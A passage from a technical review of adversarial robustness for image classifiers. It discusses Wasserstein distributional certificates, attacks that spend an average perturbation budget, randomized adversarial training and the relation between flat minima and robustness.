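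The MNIST certificate may also be too low, because the 15 steps of gradient ascent may have missed the maximum on the 2% of training images that failed the curvature check. If the loss can reach 10, those images could add up to 0.2 to the average surrogate, a large amount for a model that classifies nearly every unaltered digit correctly.

Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with ordinary training and with three other forms of adversarial training, including PGD, each with an ℓ2 radius of √ρ̂. All five models classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under 15-step PGD attacks in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, every adversarially trained model did better than the ordinary one, and WRM did best.

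The paper attributes WRM's advantage to a flatter loss around the inputs. At a given penalty, the average squared distance the attack moved test images differed by orders of magnitude between models and was smallest for WRM. But small gradients can also hinder the attack, so the PGD results alone do not prove that WRM is more robust.

WRM lost its advantage under larger attacks. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ to train against a stronger attacker, the differences between methods became less apparent. Compared with models trained on larger ℓ∞ attacks, WRM was more accurate on unaltered images and under imperceptible attacks, but less accurate under large ones, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Penalising perturbations by their squared ℓ∞ distance does not solve this problem in a principled way. That penalty does not add curvature in every direction, so a large γ no longer guarantees that the attacker's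 objective has a single peak, and Sinha and colleagues had to use a heuristic search.

### A certificate for a particular test set

One can avoid the covering numbers by applying duality directly to a test set. Let P_test give equal weight to m labelled test examples Z_1, …, Z_m. For every γ and ρ, and with no probability involved,

(1/m) Σ [ sup over z with c(z, Z_j) ≤ ρ of loss(θ; z) ] ≤ sup over P with W(P, P_test) ≤ ρ of E_P[ loss(θ; Z) ] ≤ γρ + (1/m) Σ φγ(θ; Z_j).

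The expression on the left is the average loss when an attacker may change each example by up to ρ, so the same computed number is also an upper bound on the average loss from an attacker with a fixed perturbation limit per image.

This certificate covers only those m examples and alterations of them. It also needs labels. Sinha and colleagues suggest that one could use assigned or predicted labels, but a bound computed with the model's own predictions measures how sensitive those predictions are, not whether they are correct.

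Hoeffding's inequality can extend the test-set calculation to P0 if the test examples are independent draws from P0 and nobody used them to choose θ or γ. For a loss between 0 and M, this adds M√(t/(2m)) to the right-hand side. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the added term is about 0.015M, however many weights the model has. It is much smaller than the corresponding term in the theorem for training data because it covers only one model, fixed in advance, rather than every model in the family. The bound still requires a known limit on the loss and, like every certificate in this section so far, the true value of φγ.

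### When the search misses the maximum

Gradient ascent can only return φγ or something lower, and a value that is too low can make the supposed upper bound false.

The single ReLU from the previous section shows how this happens. Suppose every training example lies at −0.1 and γ = 2, so that gradient ascent returns a surrogate of 0 instead of 0.025. For a budget of ρ = 0.0625, the computed certificate is 2 × 0.0625 + 0 = 0.125. But an attacker can use the full budget to move every example by 0.25, to 0.15, which produces an average loss of 0.15. This loss exceeds the computed certificate, so the certificate is not a valid upper bound. With the true surrogate, the certificate is 0.15, equal to the loss the attacker achieves.

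When the penalised loss is strongly concave, training still works with a slightly inaccurate maximum, but a certificate must not be lower than the true worst-case loss.

Strong concavity also makes it possible to correct for a search that stops short of the maximum. Suppose the penalised loss curves downwards by at least λ in every direction, and its gradient has length g where the search stopped. The true maximum is then at most g²/(2λ) above the value found there. With g = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, adding 0.01 to the computed surrogate restores a valid upper bound. However, nobody has a useful value of λ for a large network.

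### Newer guarantees for finite samples

In the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, the inequality holds for all γ at once, but their short proof deals with variation in the weights and does not explain how to handle the unlimited range of γ. Birrell and Shen strengthen the statistical argument by treating that range explicitly. They show that the surrogate is nearly constant in γ once the penalty γ exceeds a certain value, so a finite grid of smaller values covers the rest.

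Their theorem also shows that, with high probability, the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the family can achieve around the training sample is neither much higher nor much lower than the lowest achievable around P0. A model that is nearly optimal for the training problem is therefore nearly optimal for the real one. The result covers a wide range of transport costs, including the fixed radius of ordinary adversarial training and its softened versions, and the error does not depend on the budget. Birrell and Shen point out that one earlier bound, by contrast, contains a factor that grows as the budget shrinks, and that others do not approach zero as the sample grows with the budget fixed. They also cover methods that give extra weight to the hardest examples, though only for classification.

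The assumptions remain demanding. The loss must be bounded and must not change faster than a fixed rate as the input moves, and the covering numbers must be finite. For a fixed attack radius, weights confined to a ball of radius 1 and a loss between 0 and β, the complexity term is at most 24√(2Lβk/n). If L and β are both 1, this limit is about 44 for 100,000 weights (k) and 60,000 images (n), although the loss itself cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that training brought the worst-case loss on the sample within a known distance of its lowest possible value. Nobody can verify this for a neural network, so the problem of the inexact maximum remains.

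*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) avoids the search. It starts from a rate function, which gives the largest rise in loss that an attacker can cause by moving an example up to a distance t. Taking the maximum over all examples at each t gives a curve, and the lowest concave curve above it bounds how much the average loss can rise in a Wasserstein ball around the sample. The loss need not be differentiable, or even continuous.

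Suppose every example has a loss of 0, which jumps to 1 once the example moves by 0.5. The gradient at each example is zero, so a gradient-based estimate of the damage from a small attack is also zero, while a bound based on the steepest slope is infinite because of the jump. The lowest concave curve above the loss rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the distance moved goes from 0 to 0.5. If the attacker may move the data by 0.1 on average, this curve bounds the average loss at 0.2. The bound is exact, since the attacker can reach it by moving a fifth of the mass by 0.5.

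Chu's bound can be loose when examples differ, because it is calculated as if every example were as fragile as the most fragile one. If half of the mass has to move by 0.5 to reach the jump and the other half by 5, an average movement of 0.5 can raise the loss by only 0.55, but the bound is 1.

Computing the rate function exactly for a deep network is usually intractable, so Chu bounds it layer by layer with an "adversarial score". The score is a true upper bound and does not depend on gradient ascent finding a maximum. For saturating units such as the sigmoid, whose output levels off, the score is lower than a bound based on the steepest slope. For ReLUs, linear layers and cross-entropy loss, the two are equal, so for an ordinary ReLU network the score is no tighter than the loose bound from multiplying the layers' steepest slopes.

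Chu's ball is centred on the training sample, so the result covers P0 only if the ball is large enough to contain P0. The required radius does not depend on the number of weights, but with N examples and inputs of dimension n it shrinks only as N^(−1/n). For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this factor is 0.986, and halving it would take 2^784 times as many images. Chu gives the example of a network the size of the language model GPT-3 with a billion samples, for which a conventional complexity bound contains a term of about 365. Chu's approach removes that term, but at an input dimension of 12,288 the factor N^(−1/n) is 0.998, so the billion samples barely reduce the required radius.

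Kim and Kwon (2026) find the same dependence on dimension in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*. They let the learner choose any classifier, including ones that assign probabilities to the classes, and define the loss as 1 minus the probability of the right class. A classifier that is optimal for the sample then has an expected excess risk over P0 of order n^(−1/d), where n is now the sample size and d ≥ 3 is the input dimension. For bounded data, they replace d with a number just above the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. With d = 15 instead of 784, n^(−1/d) is 0.48 for 60,000 images.

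Kim and Kwon's main results are central limit theorems, which describe how the best achievable risk varies from one training sample to another. As the sample size n grows, the risk's fluctuations around its expected value approach a normal distribution with a width proportional to 1/√n. That expected value may differ from the risk under P0, so error bars based on this theorem could be centred on the wrong value. Kim and Kwon remove the bias by adding noise to the inputs, but the theorem then concerns the noisy version of the problem. Both theorems require a certain optimal solution to be unique, and Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness only for two classes and under further conditions on the data. The theorems also concern the best classifier of any kind, so they do not bound the loss of a particular trained network.

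Kim and Kwon need a transport cost that rises gradually, and they use an example to show what goes wrong with a fixed radius. Three equally likely classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move each by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. The attacker can move all three to (0, 0), where the best classifier can only guess, so the risk is 2/3. If the third class starts slightly further to the left, the attacker can no longer move it to a point that either of the others can reach, and the risk drops to 1/3 however small the shift.

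## From average loss to individual errors

A distributional certificate bounds the average loss, but people who rely on a classifier usually want to know how many of its predictions an attacker can make wrong, and which ones. That depends on how the attacker may distribute the perturbation budget across inputs and on how the loss relates to classification error.

### What an average budget buys

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and each is at distance 1 from the nearest input the model misclassifies. Let the budget be ρ = 0.09 in squared distance. An attacker who can move each image by at most √ρ = 0.3 causes no errors. But an attacker who only has to keep the average squared distance within 0.09 can cause nine errors by moving nine images by 1 and leaving the other 91 alone, because 9 × 1²/100 = 0.09.

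When the distances differ, the attacker starts with the images closest to an error and continues until the budget runs out. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a finite data set the worst error rate in a Wasserstein ball is the solution to a fractional knapsack problem, where each image is an item whose weight is its distance to the nearest error.

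Suppose the model already misclassifies 5 of the 100 images, while 10 lie at distance 0.2 from an error, 20 at distance 0.5 and 65 at distance 1. The attacker's total budget is 100 × 0.09 = 9. Breaking the 10 nearest images uses 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, and breaking the next 20 uses 20 × 0.25 = 5. The remaining 3.6 is enough to break the equivalent of 3.6 images at distance 1, since the attacker can move part of an image's probability mass. The worst-case error rate is therefore 38.6%, compared with 15% if the attacker could move each image by at most 0.3.

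Duality gives the same figure. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the robust surrogate φγ is 1 for an image that is already wrong. For a correctly classified image at distance d from an error, it is 1 − γd², or zero if that is negative. With γ = 1, the bound is

0.09 + (5 × 1 + 10 × 0.96 + 20 × 0.75 + 65 × 0)/100 = 0.386.

Computing these distances exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. But the surrogate falls as the distance grows, so a proved lower bound on each distance still gives a valid upper bound on the worst error rate. An attack that finds errors gives upper bounds on the distances, and hence a lower bound on the worst error rate.

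The size of the budget also affects which model is best. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a finite data set and a small enough budget, the best model makes the fewest errors on the unaltered data and, among models that tie, keeps the closest correctly classified point as far as possible from an error. With a larger budget, the best model maximises the average distance to an error over some fraction of the data, the points closest to an error. For linear classifiers, they turn the problem into minimising a ramp loss plus a penalty on the coefficients. A ramp loss levels off, so a point's loss stops growing once the point is far enough on the wrong side. The problem is not convex, but ordinary descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their tests.

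An attacker with an average budget is stronger than one held to the same limit on every image, but a certificate against the stronger attacker still doesn't show that any particular image is safe. If the worst error rate is at most 9%, at most nine of the 100 images can lie within 0.3 of an error, but any of the 100 could be among them.

The exception is a bound so low that an error on even one image would exceed it. With m equally weighted test images, a bound below 1/m proves that every image is safe within √ρ. For 10,000 images, the bound would have to be below 0.01%.

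### Turning a bound on loss into a bound on errors

When a classifier gets an input wrong, some wrong class has a probability at least as high as the right one. The right class therefore has a probability of at most one half, and the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. On correct answers the loss is never negative, so they cannot cancel out the errors. Over any distribution, the average loss is at least 0.693 times the error rate, and so

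worst error rate in the ball ≤ distributional certificate / 0.693.

A certificate of 0.1 limits the error rate to 14.4% on every distribution in the ball. A certificate of 0.8 gives a limit of 115%, which any classifier meets. The result is useful only for certificates below 0.693, and it holds only if the certificate is valid.

A strong model can still get a vacuous result. For example, a ten-class model that always gives the right class a probability of 0.45 and each of the others about 0.06 never makes an error, but its loss is 0.80 everywhere. Confident errors also loosen the bound. If an attacker pushes the probability of the right class down to 0.001, the loss on that image is 6.9, enough to account for about ten errors at 0.693 each.

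The conversion also depends on the loss. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, work out the range of several common losses on right and wrong answers. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. It is at least zero on errors but has no lower limit on correct answers. A few very confident correct answers can therefore offset many errors in the average, so a bound on this average cannot be converted by division into a bound on the error rate.

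Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, propose a sharper but only approximate conversion. They estimate that the accuracy lost to an attack is at most

(rise in the worst-case average loss) / (average loss on wrong answers − average loss on right answers),

where the two averages in the denominator come from the unaltered data. Suppose that a model is 90% accurate, with an average loss of 0.2 on right answers and 2.2 on wrong ones, and that an attacker can raise the overall average from 0.4 to 0.6. The formula allows a loss of 0.2/2 = 10 percentage points, which leaves 80% accuracy. Division by 0.693 proves only that accuracy is at least 13%.

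However, new errors may have much lower losses than old ones. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary can have a loss of 0.693, which is 0.493 more than before. A rise of 0.2 in the average could then come from new errors on 41% of the images, leaving only 49% accuracy. Bai and colleagues prove their formula only in the limit of small attacks, and they assume that such attacks rarely succeed. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their estimated minimum accuracy for some networks was higher than the accuracy AutoAttack had measured, so the estimate is not a certificate. Its advantage is speed. For one large network and 100 images, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds, while this estimate and a quick upper bound together took 1.46 seconds.

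### Why a lower worst-case loss need not mean fewer errors

Trainers also use worst-case loss to choose between models. A valid bound is not enough for this, because the model with the lower worst-case loss should also have the lower worst-case error rate. The revised version of Le and colleagues' paper, first posted in October 2025, contains two theorems on when the two rankings agree. Both apply to attackers who cannot change labels, whether the budget limits the average or the maximum distance they move data points.

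According to the first theorem, a loss ranks every pair of models by worst-case error rate, for every finite data set and every radius, only if it has the form

loss = b_y + a · (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right),

with a > 0. The number b_y may depend on the label y but not on the model's answer. In other words, only the zero-one loss works, up to scale and a label-dependent offset.

This form works because the attacker cannot change how often each label occurs. The offsets therefore have the same average for every allowed distribution and every model, and the rest of the average loss is a positive multiple of the error rate.

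To show that no other loss works, Le and colleagues first consider the case without an attacker. Suppose that a loss gives different values to two correct answers, as cross-entropy does. One model is always right but gives the right class a probability of 0.6, so its average loss is 0.51. Another gives the right class 0.99 on 90% of the data and 0.4 on the rest, which it gets wrong. Its average loss is lower, about 0.10, although it makes more errors. A loss that ranks models correctly must therefore give all correct answers the same value.

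The extra loss for an error must also be the same for all errors on a given label. Otherwise a model with mild errors on 60% of the data could have a lower loss than a model with severe errors on 40%. It must be the same across labels too, since a model could otherwise reduce its loss by making more errors on labels where each error adds less loss.

The proof then reintroduces the attacker. Le and colleagues place the data points very far apart and have each model give constant scores in a wide region around each point. To change an answer, the attacker must move probability mass a long way. It can do this for only a negligible share of the data, so the models rank in the same order with the attack as without it.

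The second theorem shows that the rankings can disagree almost completely. For any radius, there are a data set and two models such that the first makes no errors under any allowed attack, while the second has a worst-case error rate arbitrarily close to 100% but a lower worst-case loss. This holds for cross-entropy, the margin loss and several other common losses.

A numerical example has one image, ten classes and an attacker whose root-mean-square move is at most ε. Model A assigns the right class probability 0.99 everywhere except at a single point at distance ε/√0.95 from the image, where it assigns the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The attacker can move 95% of the image's mass to that point, so the worst error rate is 95% and the worst average loss is about 0.68. Model B assigns the right class 0.15 everywhere and each of the other nine classes about 0.094. It never makes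 an error, but its loss is always 1.90.

A better search for the worst distribution would not remove this reversal, because both worst-case losses in the example are exact. However, the example relies on a model whose scores jump at one isolated point, and an ordinary network's scores cannot do this. Le and colleagues therefore also looked for reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks, comparing a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with eight others. For each network, they collected altered images and chose the mixture that maximised either the error rate or the average cross-entropy.

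On the full test set, one of the eight networks had higher accuracy than the ResNet-18 under attack but also higher cross-entropy. This held whether the budget limited the average distance, the average squared distance or the longest distance. A further test used a single image for each of the eight pairs of networks. In each pair, one network misclassified the unaltered image, while the other correctly classified it and all the altered versions in its collection. The network that was wrong had the lower worst-case cross-entropy in all eight pairs.

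Le and colleagues chose these single images to produce the reversal, so the result shows that it occurs in trained networks but not how often. They also tested only finite collections of altered images, so a network that made no errors in this test may still have adversarial examples near these images.

The bound on the error rate still holds. Model A's worst loss of 0.68 limits its error rate to about 98%, and its true worst error rate is 95%. For model B, the bound is far above 100% and the true rate is zero. Any model with a worst-case error rate close to 100% must have a worst-case cross-entropy close to 0.693 or higher. The most extreme reversals can therefore occur only where the bound computed from the loss is close to useless.

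Two informative certificates can still rank models in the wrong order, though the reversal is milder. Certificates of 0.1 and 0.2 limit the error rates of two models to 14.4% and 28.9%, but the second model may make fewer errors. Proving that the first is more robust also requires an attack within the same ball that makes the second fail on more than 14.4% of its inputs.

### Attacks that spend an average budget

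Standard attacks are a poor source of such evidence because they limit the change to each image separately. Bai and colleagues point out that even researchers who trained models against shifts of the whole distribution had tested them with per-image attacks. Bai's group wanted an attack whose average budget could be set in advance, which WRM's fixed penalty does not allow.

They start from the best attack for a very small budget. If the root-mean-square move is limited to δ, each image should move in the direction that raises its loss fastest, by a distance of

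δ × (size of its gradient) / (root mean square of all the gradient sizes).

For two images with gradients of size 1 and 3 and δ = 0.5, the moves are about 0.22 and 0.67, the same split as in the earlier regression example. The W-PGD attack repeats such steps and rescales all the moves after each step to keep them within the budget. If the limit applies to the longest move instead, all images move equally far and the method becomes ordinary PGD.

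The choice of loss matters even more here than in a per-image attack. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attacker who maximises it uses budget on existing errors. Bai and colleagues instead adapt the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack. DLR measures the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Bai and colleagues set this loss to zero once an image is misclassified and call the result ReDLR. Misclassified images then have no gradient and receive no further budget.

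They attacked the leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. These are the average accuracies:

| Attack | What the budget limits | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | each image's move | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD with cross-entropy | root-mean-square move | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD with DLR | root-mean-square move | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD with ReDLR | root-mean-square move | 45.46% | 61.69% |

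The average budget permits everything that AutoAttack is allowed to do, so the 61.32% and 79.00% in the ℓ∞ column mean that the search failed to find stronger attacks the budget allows. With ReDLR, the attack lowered average accuracy by 12 points more than AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm and 14 points more in the ℓ2 norm. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) also argues that attacking the whole distribution disrupts a fixed classifier more effectively than attacking each image separately.

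The networks' ranking also changed. In the ℓ∞ experiments, a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 70.69%, but fell to 55.17% under W-PGD. A 2021 network by Gowal and colleagues fell only from 66.11% to 59.34%, which put it first under W-PGD. Another 2021 network, by Rebuffi and colleagues, fell from 66.58% to 47.97%. The new ranking is provisional, since a network may keep more accuracy only because the attack works less well on it.

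One of Bai and colleagues' own tests confirms that W-PGD misses errors. They used an older attack by Carlini and Wagner to look for the smallest change that would cause each of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs to be misclassified. It got all 1,000 misclassified. They then gave W-PGD a budget equal to the root mean square of those changes, and it got 934 misclassified. The older attack's altered images fit the same budget, so the true worst-case accuracy was zero rather than the 6.6% measured with W-PGD. W-PGD took about 50 minutes and the older attack took 4.5 hours, though they ran on different hardware.

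Le and colleagues treat finding errors and allocating the budget as separate steps. For each correctly classified image, their method selects the highest-scoring wrong classes (three for CIFAR-10) and changes the image step by step to raise each one's score relative to the correct class. When the prediction changes, the method repeatedly halves the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one, which leaves the altered image just past the decision boundary. It keeps the error it finds closest to the original image.

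The second stage decides how much of each image's probability mass to move to its altered version. Le and colleagues do this with a linear program that maximises the error rate within the budget. With one altered version per image, the solution is the knapsack rule, which starts with the images that use the least budget to get misclassified. At most one image needs its mass split. As with any attack, the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy.

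The next table gives accuracies for one ResNet-18 on each of three test sets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm. In the last two columns, the budget limits the root-mean-square move.

| Test set and radius | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, limit per image | W-PGD | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% |
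| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 2.65% |

If the budget limits the average distance instead of the average squared distance, long moves use less of it, and the same method lowers the three accuracies to 12.89%, 2.03% and 1.30%.

Part of the improvement comes from allocating the budget well. Le and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network at the nominal radius and at four times that radius, pulled the altered images back towards the boundary and allocated the budget with the linear program. This left 34.96% accuracy under the root-mean-square limit. Their own search lowered accuracy to 25.19% and took 4 minutes instead of 104. Under a per-image limit, however, their search was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 58.54% accuracy compared with 55.54%.

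They tested 18 networks and compared their search with four others, using the linear program for each. Under the root-mean-square limit, their search gave the lowest accuracy on every network except one undefended model, whose accuracy fell to zero under all the attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that was most accurate under attack, a very large one by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The best per-image attack in this comparison reduced this to 73.82%, and the two-stage attack reduced it to 42.57%.

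These lower figures do not mean that AutoAttack overestimated robustness to changes of 8/255 per image, because the two-stage attack can change an image by as much as 32/255, an eighth of the full brightness range. The changes it needed were still modest on average. On CIFAR-10, it made the model misclassify about 59% of the images within the budget, so the root-mean-square change among those images was at most 10.4/255. A limit per image is the more natural assumption for an attacker who can alter only one image, since that attacker has no budget to transfer from others.

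Such attacks also set a minimum for any certificate on the same test set. The two-stage attack causes the ResNet-18 to misclassify 74.81% of the CIFAR-10 test data. Each error has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so no valid certificate for that network, norm and radius can be below 0.52. For the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, the minimum is 0.40.

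## Adversarial training with randomness in the perturbations or the weights

The simplest way to randomise adversarial training is to add noise to the starting point of the inner attack. Without noise, the attack takes its first step along the gradient at the original image, and training can make this gradient misleading without removing the adversarial examples nearby. The risk is greatest with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples. The network's accuracy was 79.86% under FGSM but 0.12% under 20 steps of PGD at the same ℓ∞ radius, 8/255.

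A one-dimensional case shows how a random start helps. Suppose an attacker can move an input from 0 to anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss rises gently to the right of 0 and never exceeds 0.1 there. It has a peak of 3 at −0.8, which gradient ascent reaches from any start between −1 and −0.2. Gradient ascent from 0 always goes right and misses the peak, but from a uniformly random start it finds the peak 40% of the time. Ten independent random starts all miss it only 0.6% of the time, so training on these attacks soon penalises the peak.

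In thousands of dimensions, the region that leads to a peak may be too small for any realistic number of random starts to hit. Different starts may also lead to much the same place. Dong and colleagues found that the adversarial examples PGD produced for the same image from different starts were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.56 apart, compared with 1.95 for the method described at the end of this section. Random starts improve the search, but they guarantee nothing about the alterations it misses, and they leave no noise in the finished network.

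### Gaussian noise on the weights

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, add the noise to the weights. They build on TRADES, a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues that splits the training loss in two. One part is the ordinary loss on the original image x. The other measures how far the class probabilities on an altered image x′ differ from those on x, and the attacker chooses x′ to make this difference as large as possible. With u for the noise and f for the network's output, the version with noisy weights is

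min over θ of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) + 6 · max over x′ of L(f(x; θ + u), f(x′; θ + u)) ].

The noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the average runs over both the data and the noise. The factor 6 is a common setting for TRADES.

For each batch of images, the algorithm draws one u and runs ten steps of gradient ascent on the second part with the weights θ + u. It starts each x′ a tiny random distance from x because the second part is at its minimum when the two images coincide, so the gradient there is zero and the ascent would never begin. The algorithm then holds x′ fixed and updates θ.

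The update should average over many draws of u, which would be slow. Jin and colleagues therefore expand the outputs in a Taylor series around θ. Write a for the output on the original image and b for the output on the altered one. With a single weight,

a(θ + u) ≈ a + a′u + ½a″u²  and  b(θ + u) ≈ b + b′u + ½b″u²,

where a′ and a″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weight. The zeroth-order training term compares a with b and is essentially TRADES. The first-order term compares a′u with b′u, and the second-order term compares a″u² with b″u².

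If squared difference replaces cross-entropy, the first-order term averages σ²(a′ − b′)² over the noise, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and a′ and b′ are the slopes. With σ = 0.01 and slopes of 30 and 10, this is 0.04. If both slopes are 30, it is zero, even though one output is now more sensitive to the weights. So the term makes the network respond to weight changes in the same way on original and altered images, but does not necessarily make it respond less.

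The derivation of the algorithm's loss from the noisy objective has two weak steps. One is the separation of the three orders, where Jin and colleagues claim that the loss of a sum is at most the sum of the losses, citing local convexity and Jensen's inequality. But Jensen's inequality applies to averages, and convexity does not imply the claim for sums. For example, squared difference is convex, but the squared difference between 1 + 1 and 0 + 0 is 4, while the squared difference between 1 and 0, counted twice, is only 2. The sum of the three terms may therefore not be an upper bound on the noisy objective.

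The other weak step concerns how they compute the first- and second-order terms. For each unit in a layer, they add up the derivatives of a − b with respect to that unit's weights. If v is the list of these sums, the first-order term becomes

½ L(b, v) + ½ L(a, −v),

and the second-order term has the same form with second derivatives. Derivatives of 5 and −5 cancel in such a sum, so v can be zero while the two images respond very differently to the weights. Neither u nor σ appears in these terms any more. The noise still affects training, but only through the altered images, which the algorithm finds with noisy weights.

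### Accuracy with and without the extra terms

Jin and colleagues tested the method by adding it to TRADES and to a stronger variant with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the weights in a harmful direction before each update. The CW attack in this table runs 20 steps of PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. All networks use the same large architecture, WideResNet-34-10, and all attacks have an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255.

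| Data and training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.65% | 56.68% | 54.49% | 53.0% |
| with both extra terms | 85.98% | 58.47% | 56.13% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES and AWP | 85.17% | 59.64% | 57.33% | 56.2% |
| with both extra terms | 86.12% | 61.45% | 58.22% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60.22% | 32.11% | 28.93% | 26.9% |
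| with both extra terms | 62.93% | 33.36% | 29.61% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES and AWP | 60.38% | 34.09% | 30.78% | 28.6% |
| with both extra terms | 64.71% | 35.73% | 31.41% | 30.2% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also rises, by 0.95 to 4.33 points, whereas improving robustness usually lowers it. Each pass through the data takes 42% longer than with plain TRADES and needs twice the memory. Most of the benefit comes from the first-order term. On CIFAR-10 with plain TRADES, that term alone brings accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.0%.

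The gains are small enough that details of the evaluation matter. Jin and colleagues report each method's highest accuracy under attack across saved checkpoints, which somewhat inflates every result. On a smaller network, a ResNet-18, they tried five weightings of the extra terms, and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 48.4% to 50.3% with no clear trend. The paper gives 50.3% for the best of these settings in one place and 50.8% in another. On VGG16, an older design, the method added 0.1 and 0.2 points under AutoAttack, while the standard deviation over three runs was as high as 0.4. The baselines have no weight noise, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the derivative terms.

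The trained network is the fixed function f(x; θ), unlike the mixtures of classifiers that draw a new model at each prediction. This makes its AutoAttack figures easier to trust than those for a random defence, though they are still upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. Jin and colleagues prove no bound on robustness, and they call the theory in their appendix "un-rigorous" and say it is not a contribution. The CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, described in the previous section, has since scored far higher.

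### The argument from flat minima

Jin and colleagues attribute their gains to flat minima, regions of weight space where the loss barely changes when the weights do. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) explains why flatness might help. Training finds weights that are good for the training examples, but the best weights for new examples are slightly different. If the two optima are 0.1 apart along one weight and the loss has curvature 2 in that direction, the mismatch raises the loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. With curvature 200, it raises the loss by 1.

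The problem is acute in adversarial training because of robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked test images starts to climb partway through training while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. In one CIFAR-10 run by Stutz and colleagues, the test loss reached about 4, compared with 2.3 for uniform guessing.

Averaging the loss over small Gaussian noise in the weights adds about σ²/2 times the total curvature to the loss at the centre, or 0.5 when σ = 0.01 and the total curvature is 10,000. Training on this average would therefore favour flat regions. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses the noise-averaged loss as one of its measures of flatness. The Taylor terms of Jin and colleagues compare two outputs instead of averaging the loss, so this reasoning does not directly apply to them.

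Stutz and colleagues measure flatness on attacked images by shifting the weights at random, attacking the shifted network again and recording how much the loss rises. They limit the shift in each layer to a fixed fraction of the magnitude of that layer's weights, because otherwise rescaling a network could change its measured flatness without changing any prediction. Rescaling one of their networks changed its largest curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the scaling, without changing its robustness. Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, more robust networks were also flatter. This is a correlation, and a third factor, such as stopping training before overfitting, could produce both robustness and flatness.

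They also warn against judging flatness by eye. Networks trained with AWP looked flat along random directions in weight space but very sharp along harmful ones. Jin and colleagues rely on plots of how the loss changes with the input, not with the weights. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also infers robustness from a flatter loss around the input, supported by lower measured curvature.

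Newer work has weakened the case for inferring robustness from flatness. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for a common flatness measure in a classifier's last layer. For one image, the measure is the squared size of the weights, times the squared size of the features entering the layer, times the sum of p(1 − p) over the class probabilities p. The sum shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, it falls from 0.5 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.0198 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on which class is correct, so a confident network is flat whether it is right or wrong. Walter and colleagues found that attacks often move images out of sharp regions into large flat ones where the network is confidently wrong.

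They still argued that flatness protects a small neighbourhood of each image, and derived a radius within which the loss rises by at most a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this radius is invalid. The derivation drops the gradient of the loss because training has reached a minimum. But at a minimum only the average gradient is zero, and the gradients on single examples can be nonzero and cancel out.

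Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the loss gradients of the two label-1 examples exactly cancel that of the third. Moving one of the label-1 examples to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the bound of 0.000011. If the loss may rise by at most 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.03, but the move of 0.01 exceeds that limit.

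The omission matters in trained networks too. Using five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 test images, Opazo changed the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In 24.43% of cases, the loss rose by more than the permitted 0.10 within the supposedly safe radius.

Keeping the gradient gives a valid bound. If the features move by a distance r, the loss rises by at most

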